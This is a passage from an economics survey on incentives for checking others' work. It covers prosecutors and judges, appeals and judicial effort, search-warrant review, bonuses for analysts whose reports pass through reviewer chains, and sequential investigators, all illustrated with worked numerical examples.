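The prosecutor free-rides when (1 − γ)(T + L) < c_P, and there are two ways to prevent this. One is to raise L, the prosecutor's loss from losing in court. At 80% guilt, raising L from 5 to 16 is enough, because charging everyone then gives the prosecutor a larger expected loss than investigating, even if the judge always investigates. Only the efficient equilibrium remains. The combined loss is 12, because a prosecutor who charges only the guilty never loses in court.

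The penalty has to be much larger when guilt is more likely, because a prosecutor who charges everyone then rarely loses. If the probability of guilt is 95%, L would have to exceed 75. A smaller increase would leave all three equilibria in place. The 2020 paper also mistakenly states that such an increase makes the judge investigate less in the third equilibrium. The formula again implies more investigation, as the published version states.

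The other remedy is to raise T, the cost of a trial. This affects only the prosecutor's choice, because the prosecutor can avoid a trial by dropping the case, while the judge cannot avoid the cost once there is a charge. Raising T from 5 to 16 also removes the prosecutor's temptation to free-ride at 80% guilt. But guilty people are still tried, at the higher cost, so the combined loss is 29.6, hardly better than the 31 the remedy was meant to avoid. Christmann and Kirstein also point out that costlier trials lead prosecutors to drop some cases they would otherwise have investigated, so more guilty people go free.

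Christmann, in *Mitigation of Inefficient Strategic Behavior Prior to Court Decisions* (2023), proposes plea deals as a third remedy, with the judge offering a reduced sentence after the charge and before the trial. Suppose the prosecutor charged everyone and the judge planned to investigate at trial. Guilty defendants would accept the deal and innocent ones would refuse it, so everyone who came to trial would be innocent. The judge would then have no reason to investigate and would acquit. But if guilty defendants expected that, they would refuse the deal too. The prosecutor therefore can't count on the judge to investigate every case, and for intermediate probabilities of guilt there is an equilibrium in which the prosecutor investigates.

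This equilibrium disappears if the offer comes before the prosecutor has had a chance to investigate. Plea deals can also lead innocent defendants to plead guilty. When guilt is very likely, nobody investigates, and all defendants accept the deal because they expect a conviction at trial. Christmann cites a German government review by Altenhain and colleagues (2020), which found that about 15% of criminal cases ended in a deal. Some interviewees described defendants who pleaded guilty after a judge threatened a much harsher sentence.

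### A prosecutor who only wants to win

This assumes that the prosecutor cares about wrongful verdicts. In the published version, Christmann and Kirstein also consider an opportunistic prosecutor, who gains V from winning in court, loses L from losing, and doesn't care whether the defendant is guilty. If the judge convicted without investigating, this prosecutor would charge everyone and win every case. So the efficient equilibrium no longer exists, and the judge has to investigate.

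Raising the penalty for losing, L, can now lead to more wrongful convictions. Suppose V is 20, trials cost nothing (the published version leaves out T), and the other numbers are as before. With L at 5, the prosecutor charges everyone, the judge always investigates, and the court makes no mistakes. With L at 30, the prosecutor investigates 92% of the time and the judge only 80%, and the court convicts an innocent person in about one in 300 cases. With L at 60, the judge investigates 50% of the time, and the rate rises to about one in 120.

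The heavier penalty doesn't make the prosecutor work harder once both officials are randomising. Each official's rate of investigation, including the prosecutor's 92%, depends on what the other stands to lose. When losing hurts the prosecutor more, the judge can investigate less often and still keep the prosecutor in check. Christmann cites a similar result by Tsebelis (1991), who found that higher fines for companies lead regulators to enforce the law less often. A higher standard of proof is safer in this respect because it makes the prosecutor investigate more, impartial or not.

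An impartial prosecutor would also investigate if the judge had no power to do so, but removing that power would be a mistake if the prosecutor were opportunistic. If α is 10, an opportunistic prosecutor would drop every case in which guilt was less than 91% likely and win a conviction in every other, without anyone having investigated. Among cases in which guilt was 95% likely, one convicted person in 20 would be innocent.

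Jain and Whitmeyer (2021), in *Whose Bias?*, study a decision-maker who has no such power. Police or prosecutors want only a conviction, must spend effort to gather evidence, and must disclose everything they find. They stop as soon as the evidence is just strong enough to convict. With a threshold of 10/11, one convicted defendant in 11 is therefore innocent, even if everyone judges the evidence correctly. Innocent defendants fare worse still if the decision-maker starts out too sure of their guilt. If the police are too sure instead, an innocent defendant can benefit, because the police think the decision-maker is too sceptical and may decide that the case isn't worth pursuing. In the case that Jain and Whitmeyer solve in full, this benefit requires a fairly low standard of proof and only a slight bias.

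Impartial officials may also care too little about errors. In the published version, each official feels only part of the loss an error causes society, so they investigate fewer cases than would be best for society, even when they agree about who should investigate.

### An investigation that can fail

Christmann and Kirstein assume perfect investigations to show that the coordination problem arises even when nobody makes mistakes. But the efficient equilibrium depends on this assumption. Suppose 80% of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor's investigation always recognises guilt but mistakes one innocent defendant in ten for guilty. Then 2.4% of the people whom the prosecutor charges after investigating are innocent. Convicting everyone in this group would cost the judge an average of 24 per defendant, which is more than the 20 it costs to investigate, so the judge investigates.

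Once the judge is sure to investigate, the prosecutor loses 8.2 by investigating and 6 by charging everyone, and so stops investigating. In the only equilibrium left, the judge does all the investigating and the combined loss is 31. If both investigated, the combined loss would be slightly lower, at 28.7, because the prosecutor would keep most innocent people out of court. Investigating takes the prosecutor less effort than it takes the judge, but a small flaw in the prosecutor's investigation is enough to leave all the work to the judge. In this example, that happens when the prosecutor misidentifies more than about 8% of innocent defendants.

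### What judges do with search warrants

Search warrants in the United States provide some evidence on how judges review other officials' work. A police officer describes the grounds for a search in a sworn statement, and a judge decides whether they are sufficient. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) analysed more than 33,000 applications that police in Utah filed electronically over three years. Judges approved 93% on the first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one review in ten took a minute or less. De Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) that the correlation between length and reading time was extremely weak, although longer statements should take longer to read.

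The model predicts that judges will approve warrants quickly when they trust the police to have investigated. Fast approval is also efficient if that trust is justified. In the better equilibrium of the example, the judge convicts every defendant without investigating and makes no mistakes. A high approval rate and short reviews therefore aren't enough to show that the system is failing. They could also result from heavy workloads, or from judges having little to lose by approving a bad warrant.

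It matters whether the police did their part, and sometimes they did not. De Figueiredo and colleagues read a random sample of approved warrants and found some in which the review had clearly failed. They also describe the warrant behind the 2020 raid in which police in Louisville killed Breonna Taylor. Later investigations found that officers had lied under oath to obtain it, and the judge reportedly signed five such warrants in 12 minutes.

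## Trial courts whose verdicts can be appealed

The judge in the last section saw everyone the prosecutor charged, but an appeals court hears a case only if the side that lost at trial asks it to. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that this lets appeals correct mistakes using few resources. The losing side often knows whether the verdict was wrong, as a defendant usually knows whether he committed the crime. If only the victims of mistakes appeal, the appeals court spends its time only on cases that were wrongly decided.

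Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 trials end in the wrong verdict. Hearing every case twice would take another 1,000 hearings, but appeals take only 100. The appeals court also cannot overturn a correct verdict, because nobody asks it to review one. Real appeals courts also handle far fewer cases than trial courts. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) cites official figures showing that US federal trial courts closed 346,608 cases in the year to March 2018, while the lower federal appeals courts closed 51,832. Part of this gap exists because most federal cases end without a judgment that anyone could appeal.

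The argument requires that people who deserved to lose don't appeal, and the cost of an appeal can deter them. If a favourable verdict is worth 100 to the loser, and the appeals court reverses 80% of wrong verdicts and 10% of right ones, an appeal is worth 80 to someone who should have won and 10 to someone who deserved to lose. Any cost between 10 and 80 therefore deters only those who deserved to lose. But a court that knew this could infer that every appellant was right and reverse every verdict, and then everyone who lost would appeal. Shavell therefore assumes that the court ignores what the decision to appeal reveals. Daughety and Reinganum (2000), in *Appealing judgments*, model a court that uses that decision as evidence.

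### What an error costs the judge

In Shavell's basic model, the accuracy of trials depends only on how much the state spends on them. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, ask what happens when the accuracy also depends on a judge who knows that a higher court will correct some mistakes. In their model, the judge's effort lowers both the chance of acquitting a guilty defendant and the chance of convicting an innocent one. Without appeals, either error costs the judge αh, where h is the harm to society and α is the judge's sensitivity to that harm. (In the previous section, α meant something else, the harm of a wrongful conviction relative to that of a wrongful acquittal.)

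When appeals are possible, the losing side appeals every error, and the higher court reverses it with probability q. If the error stands, the judge still loses αh. If the higher court reverses it, the harm disappears, but the judge suffers a loss of z, mainly from embarrassment. An error at trial therefore costs the judge, on average,

(1 − q)αh + qz.

This differs from the original αh by q(z − αh). With the crime rate fixed, the judge works harder only if z is greater than αh, that is, if being overruled hurts the judge more than letting an error stand. The value of q affects how much the judge's effort changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

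Appeals make a judge work less hard if the judge cares a lot about correct verdicts and little about reputation. Shavell had considered only judges who dislike reversal, and for them appeals can only increase effort. Hübert finds the same condition in a model of civil cases, where the losing side chooses how hard to look for the judge's mistake. If the judge's inquiries are accurate enough, appeals make the judge work harder when they dislike reversal more than they value a correct outcome, and less hard when they dislike it less.

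### Errors that remain after the appeal

A judge who makes less effort makes more errors, but the appeals court then corrects some of them. Under the exponential effort rule from the two-checker model, these effects can balance. The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative. Suppose a judge who makes no effort gets 40% of cases wrong, αh is 10, each unit of effort costs 1, and the appeals court reverses half of all errors.

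| | Average cost to the judge of an error | Errors at trial | Errors after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Appeals, z = 0 | 5 | 20% | 10% |
| Appeals, z = 4 | 7 | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Appeals, z = 10 | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Appeals, z = 20 | 15 | 6.7% | 3.3% |

If the judge has nothing to lose from being reversed, the judge makes twice as many errors as without appeals, which exactly offsets the appeals court's corrections. The judge saves 0.7 units of effort per case, and society pays for an appeal in one case out of five without getting more accurate verdicts. A better appeals court may not help. If it reversed 75% of errors, the judge would make no effort at all, and 10% of cases would still end in error. The final error rate falls only if the appeals court reverses more than 75% of errors, because the judge then can't reduce effort any further.

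The row for z = 4 shows that appeals can reduce errors even though the judge makes less effort. In this example, appeals reduce errors for any positive z. The condition that z exceeds αh therefore determines whether the judge works harder, not whether appeals make final verdicts more accurate.

The exact offset depends on each unit of effort costing the same. Chopard and colleagues instead assume that each unit costs more than the last, as it would for a judge who gets tired. Such a judge cuts the most tiring work first when reducing effort, and so has less reason to cut the rest. With the exponential rule, appeals then lower the final error rate even if z is zero.

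If effort is all or nothing, allowing appeals can increase the share of cases that end in error. Suppose that taking care costs the judge 1.5 and cuts the risk of error from 20% to 2%, and that αh is again 10. Without appeals, taking care saves the judge 18% of 10, or 1.8, so the judge takes care and 2% of cases end in error. If an appeals court reverses half of all errors and z is zero, taking care saves the judge only 0.9, so the judge stops doing it. The trial court then gets 20% of cases wrong, and 10% are still wrong after appeal, five times as many as without an appeals court.

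A reversal cost of about 6.7 would be enough to make the judge careful again, and only 1% of cases would then end in error. If the reversal cost stays at zero, an appeals court that reverses fewer than one error in six does no harm, because the judge still finds care worthwhile. An appeals court that reverses more than that must catch over 90% of errors to make up for the judge's carelessness. Chopard and colleagues suggest that more skilled trial judges, or more judges per case, could be a better investment than appeals, even if they cost more.

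### How appeals change who is on trial

The crime rate may not stay the same. In the model, people commit a crime if they gain more from it than

tS × (1 − p − β),

where t is the chance of detection, S is the punishment, p is the chance that the court acquits a guilty defendant, and β is the chance that it convicts an innocent one. Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence as much as wrongful acquittals do, because they make it less safe to obey the law. If t is 50%, S is 100, p is 20% and β is 5%, the threshold is 37.5. An appeals court that reverses half of both errors raises it to about 44, so people who would gain an amount in between no longer commit the crime.

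Fewer defendants are then guilty, which changes the value of the judge's effort. Suppose an extra unit of effort lowers the risk of acquitting a guilty defendant by 10 percentage points and the risk of convicting an innocent one by 2 points. If half of defendants are guilty, the extra effort prevents an error in 6% of cases. If appeals reduce the guilty share to 40%, it prevents an error in only 5.2%. A judge for whom z equals αh, and whose effort would otherwise stay the same, now does less. If the extra effort instead lowers the risk of a wrongful acquittal by 2 points and of a wrongful conviction by 10, the figure rises from 6% to 6.8% and the judge does more. So the judge's response depends partly on which error extra effort is more likely to prevent.

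Chopard and colleagues add deterrence to the judge's motives. Accurate verdicts deter crime, and the judge benefits from seeing fewer guilty defendants because the court makes more errors with them than with innocent ones. Appeals normally weaken this motive, since the higher court would have corrected many of the errors anyway. Appeals strengthen it only if many more people are close to the new threshold than were close to the old one. With the figures above, the number of potential offenders would have to grow by more than 7% for every 1% increase in the gain from crime.

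Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, leave out the motive to deter crime because a single judge has almost no effect on the crime rate. That seems right for most courts. The change in the mix of defendants would still matter, since it affects every judge even if none of them thinks about deterrence.

In the published version, *Does the Appeals Process Reduce the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, Chopard, Fain and Roussey (2018) name three conditions under which appeals may reduce effort and make verdicts worse: the judge cares more about errors than about reputation, few potential offenders have much to gain from crime, and extra effort does more to prevent wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions.

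Wrongful convictions may weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) shows that the two errors weaken deterrence equally if people are indifferent to risk, but that wrongful convictions weaken it more if people dislike risk. In the paper's two experiments, participants chose whether to steal from one another, and the risk of wrongful punishment weakened deterrence more than the risk of wrongful acquittal did. Appeals by convicted defendants may therefore deter more crime than Chopard and colleagues assume.

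### When only one side can appeal

Since 2001, France has allowed both defendants and prosecutors to appeal verdicts in serious criminal cases. In the United States, the rule against double jeopardy prevents prosecutors from appealing an acquittal. Without appeals, either a wrongful acquittal or a wrongful conviction costs the judge αh. Under the American rule, a wrongful acquittal still costs αh, but a wrongful conviction costs (1 − q)αh + qz.

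The next table continues the exponential example, under the assumptions that half of defendants are guilty and that, at any level of effort, the judge is as likely to be wrong about a guilty defendant as about an innocent one. The percentages are error rates after any appeal.

| Who can appeal | Cost of reversal to the judge | Guilty defendants acquitted | Innocent defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
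| Nobody | – | 10% | 10% |
| Either side | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Either side | 20 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Defendants only | 0 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Defendants only | 20 | 8% | 4% |

If the judge does not fear reversal, letting only defendants appeal (double jeopardy) leaves the total number of errors unchanged but replaces some wrongful convictions with wrongful acquittals. Compared with letting either side appeal, double jeopardy moves the judge's effort back towards its level without appeals, because a socially motivated judge can no longer rely on the higher court to correct wrongful acquittals, and a judge who fears reversal knows that an acquittal cannot be reversed.

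Chopard and colleagues find that their main conclusion still holds under double jeopardy, since appeals can either raise or lower effort. They also state that the judge's concern for reputation no longer affects the deterrence motive, but their condition for the judge's best effort implies that it does, because an innocent defendant still exposes the judge to a reversal. With p at 20% and β at 5%, the judge gains 1.75 from facing an innocent defendant instead of a guilty one if z is 0, but 1.25 if z is 20.

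Their model leaves out the judge's choice of how sure to be before convicting. The decision cutoff from the first section suggests that double jeopardy would affect that choice too. If z is 20, a wrongful conviction costs the judge 15 and a wrongful acquittal 10, so the judge should convict only if guilt is more than 60% likely. If z is 0, a wrongful conviction costs only 5, so the judge should convict if guilt is more than 33% likely and leave the appeals court to free some of the innocent people convicted. Without appeals, the cutoff would be 50%.

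One-sided appeals are also common outside criminal courts. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) gives the example of the US Social Security Administration, where a person can contest a refusal of benefits but nobody contests an award. The insurer in the earlier sections is in a similar position. A wrongful refusal cost its clerk only 4, so the clerk left draft refusals unread, and 20% of refusals were wrong. Suppose every claimant with a valid claim appealed a refusal, half of them won, and each reversal cost the clerk 20 instead of 4. A wrongful refusal would then cost the clerk 12 on average. The clerk would start checking, and wrongful refusals would fall to 8.3% before appeals and 4.2% after them. The insurer would still pay as many fraudulent claims, since no claimant appeals a payment.

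### Judges who fear reversal, and judges who risk it

These examples suggest penalising judges more for reversals, such as by counting reversals in promotion decisions. But fear of reversal can also change which side a judge favours. In Hübert's model, the side with more resources makes the stronger appeal. A judge who dislikes reversal enough therefore leans towards that side in close cases. A judge who hardly minds reversal leans the other way, because the side with more resources is more likely to find a mistake and have it corrected.

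In Hübert's numerical example, a correct outcome is worth 1 to the judge, and the same effort on an appeal costs the plaintiff nearly twice as much as the defendant. An impartial judge would rule for the plaintiff whenever the plaintiff was more than 50% likely to be right. A judge with a reversal cost of 6 has to be about 56% sure that the plaintiff is right before ruling that way, and a judge with no reversal cost only about 30% sure. Both of these judges also make less effort than an impartial judge would in some close cases.

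Concern for reputation can even lead judges to make rulings that invite an appeal. In *Careerist judges and the appeals process* (Levy 2005), judges want whoever controls promotions to think them able. Able judges have good reason to trust their own reading of the law over earlier decisions, so departing from precedent suggests ability, and less able judges depart from it too. Suppose that precedent gives the right answer 90% of the time, and that a judge whose own reading is right 80% of the time disagrees with it. Precedent then has a 69% chance of being right. Levy's careerist judge departs from it anyway, although a judge who wanted only correct outcomes would follow it.

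Rulings that depart from precedent attract more appeals, which able judges welcome because the higher court will probably uphold their decisions. The least able judges avoid such rulings because a reversal would damage their reputations. Levy finds that careerist judges rule better when their promotions are controlled by outsiders, who learn the right answer only from appeals, than when they are controlled by senior judges. Levy's judges cannot become more accurate by working harder, so the model does not predict how appeals affect effort. It does weaken the case for relying on reputation, because a judge may gain more by appearing bold than by ruling correctly.

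Some evidence suggests that judges respond to the prospect of an appeal. Berlemann and Christmann (2016), in *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?*, found from the records of a German trial court that easily observed features of a case predicted whether it would be appealed. Judges made less effort when an appeal was unlikely, even after allowing for the complexity of the cases. This fits the model if these judges minded reversal more than error. But the records come from a single court, and the cases most likely to be appealed may also have been more important in other ways. It is also hard to tell whether the extra effort made the judges more accurate, because a verdict can rarely be checked the way a camera checks a tennis umpire's call.

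### When the appeals court relies on the trial record

Chopard and colleagues assume that the appeals court is equally good at correcting errors however careless the trial was. This assumption is more realistic in civil-law countries, where appeals courts reconsider the whole case, than in common-law countries such as the United States, where they rely on facts that the trial court gathered. Feess and Sarel let the trial judge's effort improve the accuracy of both courts. If that effort improves the appeals court's accuracy at least as much as the trial court's, and does not affect how often people appeal, every judge works at least as hard as they would without appeals.

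In the laboratory experiment in their 2015 draft, a participant acting as the judge can pay to raise the chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 70%, and half of all verdicts go to appeal. In one version, the appeals court is right 70% of the time whether or not the judge makes an effort. Effort then raises the accuracy of final verdicts from 60% to 70%, half the improvement it would bring without appeals. In the other version, the judge's effort also raises the appeals court's accuracy from 70% to 90%. Final accuracy then rises from 60% to 80%, so the judge has as much reason to make an effort as without appeals.

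In *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System*, Feess and Sarel (2018) report that participants made more effort when the appeals court's accuracy depended on their effort, when reversal was costly to them, and when they cared more about correct outcomes. Their model also allows the appeals court to overturn correct verdicts, which gives a judge who cares about outcomes a reason to prevent appeals by getting the case right.

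### A judge who wants the wrong outcome

The errors so far have been accidental, but Shavell's 2006 article considers a judge who prefers a wrong decision, perhaps because of a bribe or an unusual view of the law. Suppose the correct award of damages is 100,000 and an appeal costs each side 10,000. The defendant will appeal any award above 110,000, and the claimant any award below 90,000. A judge who would like to award 150,000 therefore awards 110,000, because the appeals court would cut anything higher to 100,000.

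In this model, no one appeals, and a penalty for reversal makes no difference. The biased judge wants a particular outcome, and the prospect of losing it is enough of a deterrent. An honest judge, by contrast, welcomes a reversal apart from the embarrassment, so the honest judge's effort depends heavily on z.

Shavell compares appeals with random checks of decisions. Random checks deter judges only if they are carried out, whereas the threat of an appeal can be enough. This advantage is smaller when judges cannot predict who will appeal, because some appeals then go ahead. The threat is also weaker when there are several levels of court. If there are two levels of appeal and each appeal costs 10,000, the trial judge could depart from the highest court's preferred award by up to 20,000. Letting appeals courts refuse cases saves money, and Shavell (2010) recommends it for cases with a middling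 chance of reversal, but Shavell (2006) warns that it also weakens the threat.

How well appeals restrain a biased judge also depends on who gathers the evidence. *Information Provision and Monitoring of the Decision-Maker* (Iossa and Palumbo, 2007) finds that judges abuse their position less when the two sides supply the evidence than when an independent investigator does. An earlier working paper, *Decision Rules and Information Provision* (Iossa and Palumbo, 2002), explains why. Each side hides evidence that would hurt its own case, so if no evidence comes out at trial, the losing side suspects that its opponent is hiding some and has a reason to appeal and look for it. The losing side has less reason to appeal after an honest investigator has found nothing, because there is probably little left to find.

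Suppose each case involves two searches for evidence, and each search succeeds half the time. If an investigator does the searching, the judge sees no evidence in 25% of cases. If the two sides do it, the judge sees none in 50% of cases, and in half of those one side is hiding evidence. The investigator is therefore the better choice when there are no appeals, but the two sides may be better when there are, because they are more likely to catch a judge who abuses the lack of evidence.

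Stronger appeals of this kind would restrain a biased judge but could give an honest judge less reason to work. If αh is 10 and reversal costs the honest judge nothing, raising the share of errors that the appeals court reverses from 50% to 75% halves that judge's average cost of an error, from 5 to 2.5.

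## An analyst whose work passes through many reviewers

When an appeals court corrects most of a trial judge's errors, it is harder to tell from the final verdicts how careful the judge was. The problem grows when many people revise the work. Suppose an analyst at the insurer investigates each claim and recommends paying or refusing it, and several reviewers then revise the recommendation in turn. The insurer cannot observe the analyst's effort, and if the final decision is right, either the analyst was right or a reviewer corrected the analyst's mistake.

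Ye (2026) asks in *Washed Out by the Crowd* how an employer can still reward the analyst. This first version, dated July 3, 2026, contains the model, the comparison of two kinds of bonus and the results on long chains. Ye has since retitled the paper *Incentivizing Work to Be Reviewed* and revised the abstract, which now includes the result that better information for the manager can raise the cost of sustaining effort.

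In the first version, each question has two equally likely answers. The analyst chooses high or low effort and files a report, which is more likely to be right if effort was high. Each reviewer then sees the previous decision and some fresh private evidence, and tries to choose the right answer. The reviewers assume the analyst chose high effort, so they treat a given report the same way whether or not this is true. Effort therefore affects the final decision only by making the first report more likely to be right.

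### Preservation and repair

Two probabilities describe what the reviewers do to the first report. Preservation, S, is the probability that a correct report leads to a correct final decision. Repair, R, is the probability that a mistaken report leads to a correct final decision. Repair fails with probability 1 − R, in which case the analyst's mistake survives to the end.

Suppose the analyst's report is right 90% of the time with effort and 60% without it. The reviewers preserve 95% of correct reports and fix 80% of mistaken ones. The final decision is then right in 93.5% of cases with effort (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80%) and 89% without it, so review narrows the gap from 30 points to 4.5.

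The insurer could instead pay the analyst a bonus when the final decision agrees with the first report. They agree when the reviewers keep a correct report or fail to correct a mistaken one, which happens with probability 87.5% if the analyst makes an effort and 65% if not, a difference of 22.5 percentage points. If effort costs the analyst 9, the smallest bonus that makes it worthwhile is 9/0.225 = 40.

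| The analyst earns a bonus if | With effort | Without effort | Gap | Bonus needed | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first report is right | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 30 | 27 |
| The final decision is right | 93.5% | 89% | 4.5 points | 200 | 187 |
| The first report and final decision agree | 87.5% | 65% | 22.5 points | 40 | 35 |

In general, review multiplies the original gap by S − R if the bonus depends on final correctness, and by S + R − 1 if it depends on agreement. When both multipliers are positive, agreement is the better measure if R is more than one half. Preservation raises both multipliers equally, so the measures differ only in how often an analyst who made a mistake gets the bonus. In the example, reviewers repair 80% of mistakes and miss 20%, so that analyst gets a bonus for final correctness 80% of the time and a bonus for agreement 20% of the time.

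Agreement is evidence of good work only if the reviewers would probably have objected to bad work. If they sign everything unread, S is 100% and R is zero. The first report and the final decision then always agree, so a bonus for agreement gives the analyst no reason to work. A bonus for final correctness keeps the whole 30-point gap, because the reviewers never change the report.

The best measure is the accuracy of the first report, but the insurer must keep that report and find out the truth. It can investigate only a random tenth of claims and pay 300 for each correct first report among them, which gives the analyst the same incentive as paying 30 for every correct first report. Ye also suggests estimating S and R from cases where the truth is known, so that an employer can tell which of the other two bonuses could be smaller.

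The 4.5-point gap is also how much the analyst's effort improves final decisions, so effort that costs 9 is worthwhile only if a right decision is worth at least 200 more than a wrong one. Strong review makes early effort harder to see in the outcome, but also less valuable.

### When better information raises the cost of effort

In the first version, Ye proves that a more detailed record never weakens incentives if the reviewers behave as before, because the employer can always ignore the extra detail. The proof doesn't cover information that changes the reviewers' decisions, and the first version's formulas show one way such information could produce the result in the later abstract.

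Suppose the manager makes the final decision, and better information raises preservation from 95% to 99% and repair from 80% to 95%. If the analyst makes an effort, the share of correct final decisions rises from 93.5% to 98.6%. But that effort now adds only 1.2 points to the share, down from 4.5, so the bonus needed to motivate it rises from 200 to 750. If the manager instead pays for agreement with the analyst, the bonus needed falls from 40 to 32, because effort now raises the chance of agreement by 28.2 points, up from 22.5.

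### Longer chains

The first version also includes a numerical example in which the report is right 65% of the time with effort and 55% without. Each reviewer sees only the previous decision and one new piece of evidence. The next table gives the results, with bonuses calculated for an effort cost of 5.

| Reviewers | Final decision right, with effort | Gap in final correctness | Gap in agreement | Bonus for correctness | Bonus for agreement |
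|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 5.7 points | 1.8 points | 88 | 276 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 3.8 points | 2.7 points | 133 | 185 |
| 3 | 70.3% | 2.7 points | 3.2 points | 185 | 154 |
| 5 | 71.7% | 1.6 points | 3.9 points | 311 | 130 |
| 10 | 73.5% | 0.7 points | 4.5 points | 750 | 111 |

Adding a third reviewer raises the chance of repair from 45% to 53% and makes agreement a better measure than correctness. If the employer can pay at most 200, a bonus for correctness works with up to three reviewers, and a bonus for agreement works with two or more.

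The first report influences the final decision only if every reviewer passes that influence on. A reviewer does this when the new evidence is too weak to outweigh the previous decision, whichever way that decision went. The probability of this is 57% for the first reviewer, 66% for the second and 72% for the third. Multiplying these probabilities leaves 27% of the original 10-point gap. Later reviewers trust the previous decision more, but each still removes some of the analyst's influence. In a long chain of this kind, the bonus needed for correctness grows roughly with the square of the number of reviewers.

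Accuracy improves slowly because, in this example, even the strongest evidence a reviewer can see makes an answer only about 77% likely. Once reviewers trust the previous decision that much, nothing they see can change their minds. If they believed that the first report was 90% accurate, as in the insurance example, they would all copy it. If the analyst had secretly made no effort, the insurer's final decisions would then be right only 60% of the time, a full 30 points lower, however many reviewers signed them. The reviewers' agreement would provide no further evidence that the report was right.

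Less of the evidence is also lost if reviewers can see every earlier decision. In Ye's example, reviewers start copying after two decisions in a row agree, so an early report can have a lasting influence. If the first report (with effort) and each reviewer's evidence are 75% accurate, then in an endless chain 30% of the original gap remains in final correctness and 65% in agreement.

Extra checks can lead reviewers to abandon a correct decision. Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade*, model firms that decide in turn whether to replace a machine whose design may be faulty. Each firm sees what earlier firms did and has private evidence that is right 75% of the time. It can also pay for a test that detects a fault half the time when there is one and never gives a false alarm. A sponsor pays a bounty for proof of a fault.

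Suppose the design is as likely to be faulty as sound. If it is faulty, the chance that the firms eventually settle on keeping the machine is about 8% without the test and 14% with it, because a test that finds nothing casts doubt on evidence that would otherwise have persuaded everyone to replace the machine. If the design is sound, the test reduces the chance that they settle on replacing the machine from 31% to zero. The test therefore makes the firms more accurate overall but increases wrongful approvals. If keeping a faulty machine harms society more than about five times as much as replacing a sound one, and the firms treat the two errors alike, the test does more harm than good, even before counting its cost.

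### When one answer is safer than the other

Ye's reviewers treat both errors alike, but a wrongful refusal had so little consequence for the insurer's clerk that the clerk left refusals unread. If reviewers behave that way, no refusal is overturned, and an analyst can earn a bonus for agreement every time by refusing every claim. Agreement on a payment would still be evidence of good work, because the reviewers check payments.

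Unequal numbers of good and bad claims cause a similar problem. Suppose 90% of claims are valid, and the analyst recommends paying all of them without reading any. The analyst is right 90% of the time, as often as with effort. At the earlier rates of preservation and repair, the analyst also earns a bonus for agreement just as often, 87.5% of the time, without doing the work.

Ye's analyst cannot do this, because the report is whatever the investigation produces. Ye notes that an analyst who could choose what to write would also need a reason to report honestly. Even if honesty were not a problem, the size of the bonus should depend on which answer the analyst reports when one answer is more common. An unexpected answer that passes review may be stronger evidence of effort than an expected one.

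### Reviewers who also need a reason to work

Ye also assumes that the reviewers want the right answer and get their evidence without effort. Strulovici's *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents* (2020) drops both assumptions. Investigators act in sequence, and each decides whether to make the effort to get a piece of evidence before filing a public report. Their rewards can depend in any way on everyone's reports, but not on the truth, which no outside event reveals.

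Strulovici's main example is a doping test with two blood samples, held by different laboratories. Testing a sample uses it up, so once the first laboratory has reported, the second holds the only remaining sample and nobody can contradict it. It will file whichever report pays best and has no reason to pay for a test. The first laboratory can anticipate this, so a reward for matching the second report gives it no reason to test either, because that report won't depend on what is in the blood.

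A larger supply of samples doesn't help if everyone knows it is limited. With 1,000 samples, whoever might hold the last one has no reason to test it, which removes the reason to test the one before, and so on back to the first, so none are tested. Strulovici proves that this happens even when investigators don't know how much evidence exists, if large amounts are unlikely enough. No system of limited rewards and punishments will then get anyone to investigate.

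Incentives can work if there is always a fair chance that more evidence remains. A mathematical proof is the clearest case, since any number of people can check it without using it up. A claim file is similar, but a witness's fresh memory of an accident is not.

Suppose a repeatable test is right 75% of the time and costs 1. The inquiry starts at even odds and stops when the reports make one answer 90% likely. The first investigator receives 10 if the inquiry ends with the answer they reported. Their chance of this is 81% if they run the test and 65% if they guess. The difference is worth 1.6, which is more than the test costs, so testing is worthwhile.

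The same reward would fail later in the inquiry. If one answer is already 75% likely, another report in its favour ends the inquiry, so anyone could collect the reward by supporting that answer without running the test. Strulovici therefore makes rewards depend on how surprising a report is. Here, an investigator might receive nothing for supporting the leading answer, gain 14 for opposing it if the inquiry ends against it, and lose 6 for opposing it otherwise. Running the test and reporting the result then earns 0.5 on average after costs, while making either report without a test earns an average of zero.

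When evidence is limited, one investigator who is known to care about the truth can give everyone earlier in the chain a reason to report honestly, because they then have an honest report to match. Even a small chance that a later investigator is honest may be enough if the rewards are large. But an honest investigator whom nobody trusts does not help, because the others still expect an uninformative report. Another option is to ask the two laboratories to test at the same time and pay them to match, though they could also match by always writing "negative".

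### The order in which colleagues check one another

A manager who can personally check even one piece of work can also give the chain a reliable starting point. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) studies a team whose members work on different but related tasks. Each task has one of two answers, and closely related tasks usually have the same one. The manager knows the answer to one task and pays the other members when their reports match. The bonuses must make working the only sensible choice, so that nobody slacks just because they expect a colleague to.

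Suppose one engineer's task is close to the manager's and another's is further away. Neighbouring tasks have the same answer 90% of the time, and tasks two steps apart 82% of the time. Effort costs each engineer 10.

| Whose reports determine each engineer's bonus | Average total pay |
|---|---|
| The manager's for both | 48.1 |
| The manager's for the far engineer, then both of theirs for the near one | 45.9 |
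| The manager's for the near engineer, then the near engineer's for the far one | 45.0 |
| The manager's and the far engineer's for the near one, and the near engineer's for the far one | 42.8 |

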